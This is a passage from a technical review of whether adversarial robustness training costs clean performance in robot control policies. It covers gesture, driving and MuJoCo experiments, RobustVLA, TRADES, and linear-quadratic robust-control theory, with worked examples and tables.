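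The gesture network trained with a radius of 2 made at least one mistake in every scenario, which the researchers interpret as transient errors. Such errors can have lasting effects on this robot, because one misread image switches it on or off until the next gesture. The movement networks at levels 1 and 2 made conditional errors, failing only while driving forward, close to the situations that the safety rule covers. These errors are a problem for a robot that must pass through narrow gaps, and both networks failed in the narrow hallway.

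The 2021 paper also gives a theorem to support the claim that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors, but the theorem shows only that, under two assumptions, the expected loss is no higher inside the safety domains than outside. The assumptions are that training has pushed the worst loss inside the domains below a threshold and that the loss on the training data cannot fall below the same threshold. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions. Because the theorem doesn't compare the network with an ordinarily trained one, it cannot show that robust training created the errors outside.

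### Newer methods and a simulated car

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) asked whether later advances had changed the earlier conclusion. They tested 456 models with larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also adds harmful noise to the network's weights during training.

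The driving task comes closest to a policy with continuous actions. A network takes a camera image and predicts the curvature of the road ahead, a single real number that a simulator uses to steer the car. The training data were recordings of a human driver in summer and winter. Each combination of network and training radius then drove 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions, without any attacks. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

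Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs. Crashes became more frequent as the training radius grew towards 8 brightness levels, and no network drove safely at the larger radii. A larger network and a vision transformer performed better than the small baseline. Adversarial training made every type of network worse in autumn and at night, conditions absent from the training data. Lechner and colleagues used plain adversarial training with several gradient steps here, so the networks learnt from clean images only when the radius was zero.

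The gesture-task experiments repeated each training run with five random seeds, fine-tuned all layers of the pretrained networks, and used newly collected test images that resembled real use. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on validation images under an attack of up to 8 brightness levels.

| Network | Training radius | Clean test accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 | 93.5 | 2.3 |
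| ResNet50 | 2 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| ViT-Small | 0 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| ViT-Small | 4, with AWP | 85.5 | 58.3 |
| ViT-Large | 0 | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| ViT-Large | 8, with AWP | 88.9 | 89.7 |

ViT-Large, with 304 million parameters, is an exception to the general finding. Adversarial training with AWP raised its robust accuracy by 69 points and its clean accuracy by 3 points, though the 3-point gain is about as large as the variation between seeds. ViT-Large was still about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, the much smaller ViT-Small.

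Several other networks apparently failed to learn the task. ResNet101 at radii of 4 and 8 had a clean accuracy of about 42 per cent and a robust accuracy of about 44 per cent. "Idle" images make up 41 per cent of the test set and 45 per cent of the original dataset, so these networks probably classified almost every image as "idle".

The 2022 paper concludes that the loss of nominal accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". The gesture results do not support this if the claim refers to percentage points. ViT-Small with AWP lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 57.5 points of robust accuracy, and ResNet50 at a radius of 2 lost 17.5 and gained 53.0. The introduction makes a narrower claim, that adversarial training lowers accuracy by about ten times as much as the newer techniques recover. On the laser task, safety-domain training lowered accuracy by around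 10 points, and wider networks recovered only a few. No network with a safety guarantee reached the 80 per cent validation accuracy that the robot needs.

A good argument still supports the pessimistic conclusion. A robot that rarely meets an attacker spends nearly all its time on clean inputs, where even a small loss of accuracy can make it fail. But the strength of this argument depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, which accuracy percentages don't measure.

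Neither study tested TRADES. The 2021 paper only cites it, and the 2022 paper describes it as an alternative to the adversarial training used in that study. Their results are evidence about plain adversarial training and certified safety domains, but they don't show what effect a consistency term would have had.

### Why the findings differ

The training objective is the difference with the best evidence. In MuJoCo, the consistency penalty kept or raised the clean return on most PPO and DDPG tasks, while training PPO on attacked observations destroyed the clean return. Lechner and colleagues also trained their gesture and driving networks only on attacked images. RobustVLA keeps a clean loss alongside its robust terms. But a clean loss is not enough by itself, since safety-domain training includes one and still produced a robot that did not drive forward.

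The kind of observation also matters, because a perturbation of the same radius can do more harm when the observation has more values. If an output is linear in n inputs, with weights of equal size whose squares sum to 1, a perturbation of up to ε in each input can change the output by up to ε√n. Walker2d has 17 measurements, so a radius of 0.05 allows a change of 0.21. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a radius of 2/255 allows a change of 3.5, about 17 times as much, although each value changes far less. Real networks are not linear and their inputs have different scales, so this is only a rough guide. Image observations also cannot be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues trained with image perturbations of up to 8/255 with little loss of clean performance.

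RobustVLA's model, π0, had the advantage of being larger and pretrained, whereas the driving networks had between 0.4 and 7.7 million parameters and were trained from scratch. The ViT-Large result also suggests that size and pretraining help. But RobustVLA's short search for adversarial images also produced a weaker adversary, which may explain part of its small loss of performance on clean inputs.

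A reinforcement learning policy can still be far from its best when training stops, so a penalty that makes learning steadier can raise its clean return. A network that already classifies 98 per cent of clean images correctly has much more room to get worse than to improve. The policy also collects new data as it changes, so it can adapt to the weaker responses that a penalty encourages, whereas the driving network had only recordings of a human driver.

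Online reinforcement learning on a pretrained VLA combines both advantages. The other RobustVLA, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, uses this approach and adds regularisers while the model learns from reward. A comparison with the method of Guo and colleagues would therefore involve two differences, the source of the data and the robust term.

Finally, the studies use different measures of success. A simulated walker that moves a little more slowly loses a little return, but a delivery robot that touches one wall fails the whole scenario. The MuJoCo policies also use the same simulated body in training and in clean tests, while the car was tested in seasons that were not in its training data. A policy could therefore keep its clean return in MuJoCo but become worse at handling unfamiliar conditions, which these locomotion tests do not measure. The driving task would be well suited to comparing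 the objectives directly. Its output is a single continuous number, so the consistency term would be the squared difference between the curvatures predicted for the clean and the perturbed image.

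## Whether robustness must cost clean performance in control

Robust training left π0's clean success almost unchanged, raised the clean return of several simulated walkers, and stopped a load-carrying robot from driving forward. These results alone do not show whether some loss of clean performance is unavoidable. The argument that it is rests on three premises:

1. The policy cannot tell clean observations from perturbed ones.
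2. The best clean action changes quickly with the observation.
3. One policy must serve both the clean and the perturbed case.

Suppose an adversary can make state 1 look like state 2, and the best actions in the two states are a₁ and a₂. The policy has a single output p for this observation. Its error is |p − a₂| if the observation is clean and |p − a₁| if it is perturbed, and by the triangle inequality

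|p − a₂| + |p − a₁| ≥ |a₁ − a₂|

If the best actions are 0.2 and 0.3, the clean error and the error under attack add up to at least 0.1. A policy with no clean error has an error of at least 0.1 under attack, and halving the error under attack to 0.05 means accepting a clean error of 0.05. The strips example for classifiers has the same structure, with classes in place of actions. If the best action changes by at most L per unit of observation, a perturbation of size ε can force a total error of at most Lε.

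### Telling clean observations from perturbed ones

A MuJoCo policy usually cannot distinguish a perturbed observation from a clean one. Its input is a short list of joint angles and speeds, and a slightly wrong angle is still one the robot could have.

Camera images contain more information about an object's position. If the cup moves sideways by half a pixel, the pixels along its edge change by about half the contrast between cup and background. With a contrast of 100 brightness levels, they change by about 50, far more than RobustVLA's image radius of 8. No perturbation within this radius can turn an image of the cup in one position into a clean image of the cup half a pixel away, so the inequality does not apply to these two states. An ordinary network may still react to the perturbed image as if the cup had moved, but better training could correct this without reducing clean performance.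 Real ambiguity remains where contrast is low or where a much smaller movement requires a different action.

A robot can also compare its sources of information. Camera noise does not alter the measured joint angles, and a policy with memory of earlier images could detect a change that no physical movement explains.

The premise doesn't apply to motor errors, because they don't corrupt the observation. If robustness to motor errors unavoidably lowers clean performance, it must do so for another reason.

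### How quickly the best action changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that robustness need not reduce clean performance. They assume that the best action is the same for every observation in the ball around a state, so an adversary cannot make states that need different actions look alike. Under this assumption, the paper proves that the policy with the highest clean return also has the highest return under attack.

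The proof covers only finite sets of actions and assumes that the best action never changes within a distance ε of a state. If every state can be reached from every other in steps no longer than ε, this assumption makes the best action the same everywhere. It is therefore plausible only if the real states form separate groups more than ε apart. This may be true of video games, where two real screens usually differ by more than ε in some pixel. The assumption is false for a continuous policy such as a = −k*s, where the best action changes with every change in s.

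Li, Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the exceptional states fill a volume of about εᵈ in a state space with d dimensions. That would be right if two actions tied for best only at isolated points. But regions with different best actions usually meet along a line or surface, and the states within ε of it fill a volume proportional to ε. In a square of side 1 with one straight border across it and ε = 0.01, these states fill 2 per cent of the area instead of about 0.01 per cent.

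A later paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), restricts the adversary to observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state. This removes the conflict between robustness and clean performance by definition, but leaves open how often real disturbances would satisfy the restriction.

Another result from Li, Zhang and colleagues shows how a policy can be fragile without any conflict between states. Suppose states run from 0 to 1, and a policy is wrong only in ten intervals, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.1 apart. It makes mistakes in only 0.1 per cent of states, so its clean performance is excellent. But every state is within about 0.05 of a mistake, so an adversary that can shift observations by that much can always cause one. They prove that such cases exist even when the learnt estimates of the return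 are very accurate on average. Correcting the policy in those ten intervals would make it robust and slightly better on clean observations.

A fast change in the best action also need not be expensive to smooth out. Where the best action switches from one choice to another, the two choices are often about equally good, so a policy can move gradually from one to the other and lose little. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, turn this into a theorem. They require a smooth environment, in which rewards and the probabilities of the next state change gradually with the current state. For any κ > 0, there is then a policy that loses at most 2κ/(1 − γ) of the best clean return and whose action probabilities change by at most

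|𝒜| ln|𝒜| · L_Q/κ

per unit of state. Here |𝒜| is the number of actions, and L_Q measures how fast the expected return of a fixed action can change with the state. The policy chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely, so its probabilities shift gradually near a tie.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but the guarantee is very weak. Bukharin and colleagues also bound the return that a smooth policy can lose under observation noise, so we can add the two losses and choose the κ that minimizes the total. Suppose there are seven actions, γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, and rewards and transition probabilities change by at most 1 per unit of state. The bounds then guarantee a total loss of at most 20 only for perturbations below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. With continuous actions, |𝒜| is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Discretizing seven action dimensions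 into 256 bins each still gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ actions.

Contact also breaks the smoothness assumption. A gripper that comes down a millimetre too far to one side may hit the rim of a cup instead of enclosing it. Bukharin and colleagues expect little harm when abrupt changes occur in a tiny share of states, as in a lunar landing game with a lump-sum reward at touchdown, but in manipulation every successful grasp passes through such states.

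How much smoothing hurts performance depends on where it applies. The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the largest rate at which its action can change with the observation. Suppose the correct action changes at a rate of 2 near a cup and 0.2 in free space. A global limit of 1 halves the policy's response near the cup, where it needs precision, and has no effect in free space. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that one global constant cannot suit all regions and may rule out the best policy. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) builds on a method that smooths each policy locally, over a region set by the start and end of a single movement. It reports stronger smoothing with no loss of control performance on three benchmark tasks.

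Global limits do not always hurt performance either. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) derives a robustness guarantee from the policy's Lipschitz constant. The paper notes that limiting this constant can stop a policy from matching the demonstrator, the same trade-off as in adversarial training, but reports no significant effect on performance in practice.

The case that robustness must reduce clean performance is stronger for tasks with safety limits. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) considers tasks in which breaking a safety limit would earn more reward. The best permitted policy then has exactly as many expected safety violations as the limit allows. If an adversary can cause any more, the policy exceeds the limit, so a robust policy has to stay below the limit when it isn't attacked, and it earns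 less reward as a result.

### One policy for both cases

A robot could switch between several policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention an earlier method in which a master agent detects an adversary and chooses among a few sub-policies. If the detector were perfect, the ordinary policy would handle all clean observations, and robustness would not reduce clean performance. With an imperfect detector, the reduction depends on false alarms. If the robust policy succeeds 10 percentage points less often on clean inputs and the detector wrongly selects it in 2 per cent of clean episodes, the average success rate falls by 0.2 percentage points. An adversary who knows the detector could try to fool it too, and no detector can resolve an ambiguous observation.

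There may be no best robust policy among policies without memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues construct a small example in which some stochastic policies beat every deterministic one under attack, but no policy is best from every starting state. The designer then has to decide which states matter most, even if clean performance is not a concern.

The premise also assumes that the policy already performs as well as it can on clean observations, which may not be true when demonstrations are few or training stops early.

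### The claim of an optimal trade-off

Guo and colleagues justify their objective by stating that TRADES "provides optimal tradeoff between robustness and accuracy". An optimal trade-off would mean that no other policy is more robust without being worse on clean inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove only that their bound on a classifier's robust error is optimal, and a classifier trained to lower that bound need not have the best possible combination of robustness and accuracy.

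The claim that robustness must reduce clean performance is true in a weak sense. If training found the exact minimum of a clean loss plus β times a robust loss, with β above zero, no other policy could lower one of these losses without raising the other. But this is true of any sum of losses with positive weights, including a plain mixture of clean and adversarial loss. It also applies to losses rather than success rates, and neither gradient training nor a three-step search finds an exact optimum.

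The theorem does not apply to RobustVLA's action term, because continuous actions have no decision boundary and the term's target changes with the perturbation.

For perturbed observations, there is a simple substitute that needs no decision boundary. Let a be the correct action for an observation o, and ô the perturbed observation. Then

‖π(ô) − a‖ ≤ ‖π(o) − a‖ + ‖π(ô) − π(o)‖

The error under attack is at most the clean error plus the shift the attack causes in the action. A low clean loss and a small consistency term therefore guarantee accurate actions under attack for the observations where both are small. This supports the idea behind TRADES for continuous actions, but only for one decision at a time, because the bound does not account for how the action changes the next observation.

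### A steadier action in a less robust loop

A small linear example, made up for this report, shows what can go wrong. The state s is a single number that should be zero, such as the tilt of a pole. The demonstrator's action is −k*s, where k* is its gain, and the policy's action is −ks, with gain k. In the demonstrations, s² averages 1, and the observation of s can be wrong by up to 0.5. As in the earlier example with a squared penalty, the consistency term weakens the policy's response. Here it reduces the gain to k = k*/(1 + 0.25β).

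In the unstable system s′ = 1.2s + a, an uncorrected deviation grows by 20 per cent at each step. If the controller applies a = −k(s + η), where η is the observation error, the next state is (1.2 − k)s − kη. For gains k between 0.2 and 1.2 and observation errors of up to 0.5, the worst sequence of errors pushes the state towards a deviation of 0.5k/(k − 0.2). If there is instead a motor error of up to 0.1, the worst sequence pushes the state towards a deviation of 0.1/(k − 0.2).

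The second system, s′ = 0.9s + a, is stable even without control, because a deviation shrinks by 10 per cent at each step. For this system, the two formulas have k + 0.1 in the denominator, as long as k is at most 0.9. The demonstrator's gain k* is 0.8 in the unstable system and 0.5 in the stable one.

| System | β | Gain k | Largest shift in the action | Worst deviation, observation error | Worst deviation, motor error | Steps to remove 90% of a deviation, no errors |
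|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Unstable | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 4 |
| Unstable | 6 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 19 |
| Stable | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Stable | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Stable | 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 7 |

In the unstable system, the penalty makes the action shift less at each step, as intended. At β = 6 the largest shift falls from 0.40 to 0.16. But the worst deviation doubles because the policy corrects too weakly, and clean performance also gets worse. At β = 12 the gain falls to 0.2, and the policy no longer brings the state back to zero even with perfect observations. A gain of 1.2 gives the smallest worst-case deviation, 0.6, so the policy would have to react more strongly than the demonstrator to become more robust.

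The stable system trades clean performance for robustness to observation errors. The worst deviation caused by these errors falls from 0.42 to 0.33, but recovery without errors slows from three steps to seven. The deviation caused by motor errors also doubles. Penalising the policy's response to observations can therefore make it less robust to action noise, because the policy corrects motor errors by responding to observations.

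Making the action steadier at each step therefore does not always make the closed loop more robust. The risk is greatest in behaviour cloning, where the loss does not measure how far the state drifts. In reinforcement learning, a policy that lets the robot fall over loses reward, and this counteracts the robustness penalty. That may be one reason state-adversarial regularisation worked well on simulated walkers, even though walking is unstable. Robot arms with a good position controller are closer to the stable case.

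### What linear-quadratic theory proves

Control theory provides exact results for linear-quadratic problems, a simple class in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost at each step is a weighted sum of the squared state and action. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds two disturbances to the state, one random and one chosen by an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far. The adversary tries to raise the total cost but is penalized γ² for each unit of squared disturbance, so a large γ means a weak adversary. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.

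Unlike the search inside neural network training, this problem has an exact solution. When the controller sees the true state, Lee and colleagues obtain both the best controller and the worst disturbance from a single matrix equation. They then measure how much more the robust controller costs than the ordinary one when the adversary is absent. For a given system and a sufficiently large γ, this extra clean cost has

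- an upper bound proportional to σ²/(νγ⁴);
- a lower bound proportional to σ²η²/γ⁴.

Here σ² is the variance of the random noise. Controllability, ν, measures how easily actions can move the state in the direction that is hardest to reach, and η measures how easily disturbances can move the system while the ordinary controller is running. Robustness therefore reduces clean performance only a little if the actions can steer the state well in every direction, but much more if disturbances can push it far.

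The lower bound on the loss of clean performance is generally above zero, so the loss is unavoidable for these systems. It arises because only the ordinary controller achieves the best clean performance, and robustness requires a different gain. It does not depend on confusing observations, since the controller sees the true state.

But a little robustness adds very little to the clean cost, because the extra cost grows with the square of the difference between the two gains. For the simplest system, s′ = s + a, with a cost of s² + a² and random noise of variance 1, their formulas give the values below. The disturbance adds to the action, as a motor error would. The last column is the long-run cost per unit of squared disturbance under the worst possible disturbance, without random noise.

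| Controller | Gain k | Clean cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| Robust, γ² = 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| Robust, γ² = 3 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 2.48 |
| Most robust, γ² close to 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.00 |

The first 10 per cent reduction in worst-case cost raises the clean cost by only 0.4 per cent. The most robust controller lowers the worst-case cost by 45 per cent but raises the clean cost by 24 per cent. The TRADES results on CIFAR-10 show the same diminishing returns. The controller's gain rises with robustness, whereas the consistency penalty in the earlier example lowered it. Protecting a policy against motor errors may therefore require the opposite change from protecting it against camera noise.

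Lee and colleagues also study how well a system can predict its own state from noisy measurements. The extra prediction error caused by robustness depends on observability, which is how much the measurements reveal about the state. In a test with a single state variable, this extra error grew as the measurement became less informative. Their lower bound followed the true values closely, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. For systems with several variables, the lower bound on the prediction error is negative when the adversary is weak, which makes it uninformative.

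When a controller has to act on noisy measurements, poor controllability and poor observability compound each other. In one of the simulations, the controller balances a pole by observing a single point on it. The lower this point is, the harder it is to infer the pole's motion, and the more clean performance the controller has to give up for robustness.

These results assume a known linear system, a quadratic cost and an adversary that is penalized for its disturbances. Lee and colleagues only conjecture that the bounds depend on the system in a similar way when the adversary has a fixed budget instead. The theory also does not cover learning from data, where robust training can improve clean performance.

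### Regularisation when data are scarce

The linear example also shows that the consistency penalty can improve clean performance when demonstrations are scarce, though the same β can harm it with plentiful data. Suppose the policy estimates the demonstrator's gain of 0.8 from a few noisy demonstrations, with a standard error of 0.4. The penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero, which adds systematic error but reduces random error. Setting β = 1 lowers the expected squared error of the gain from 0.160 to 0.128, the minimum for any β. With a hundred times as many demonstrations, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the best β is only 0.01. Using β = 1 would then raise the expected squared error from 0.0016 to 0.027.

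In the 2020 image experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, by contrast, robust training reduced clean accuracy most when data were scarce. One of their illustrations fits a curve to points on a staircase. With only a few points, ordinary training draws a nearly straight line, which is a good approximation. Robust training adds slightly shifted copies of each point at the same height, so the curve has to be flat around every point. The curve is right in these small regions but bends away from the staircase between and beyond them. More training points reduce this error.

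Scarce data alone do not determine whether robust training will help or harm, because what the learner does by default also matters. In the linear example, the default estimate is unreliable and the penalty steadies it, whereas in the staircase example the default is already good and the extra points disturb it.

Whether robustness lowers clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, robust accuracy rose from 0.2 to 73.9 per cent, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent. Against small changes to every pixel, TRADES reached 84.0 per cent clean and 55.4 per cent robust accuracy. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised these figures to 89.7 and 63.1 per cent. TRADES with labelled data alone was therefore some way short of the best achievable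 trade-off, even on image classification, the task its inventors designed it for.

The equivalent in robotics would be to have an ordinary policy choose actions for unlabelled camera images, then train the robust policy to stay close to those actions. None of the robot experiments described earlier tried this.

RobustVLA's large advantage with 25 demonstrations per task fits the idea that a penalty helps when data are scarce, but the advantage appeared only under disturbance. Every method succeeded in all clean trials, so the test could not have shown an improvement in clean performance. A better test would use a task that ordinary π0 sometimes fails without disturbance, and compare several values of β at 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations. If the pattern in the linear example holds here, the β that gives the highest clean success rate should decrease as the number of demonstrations grows.
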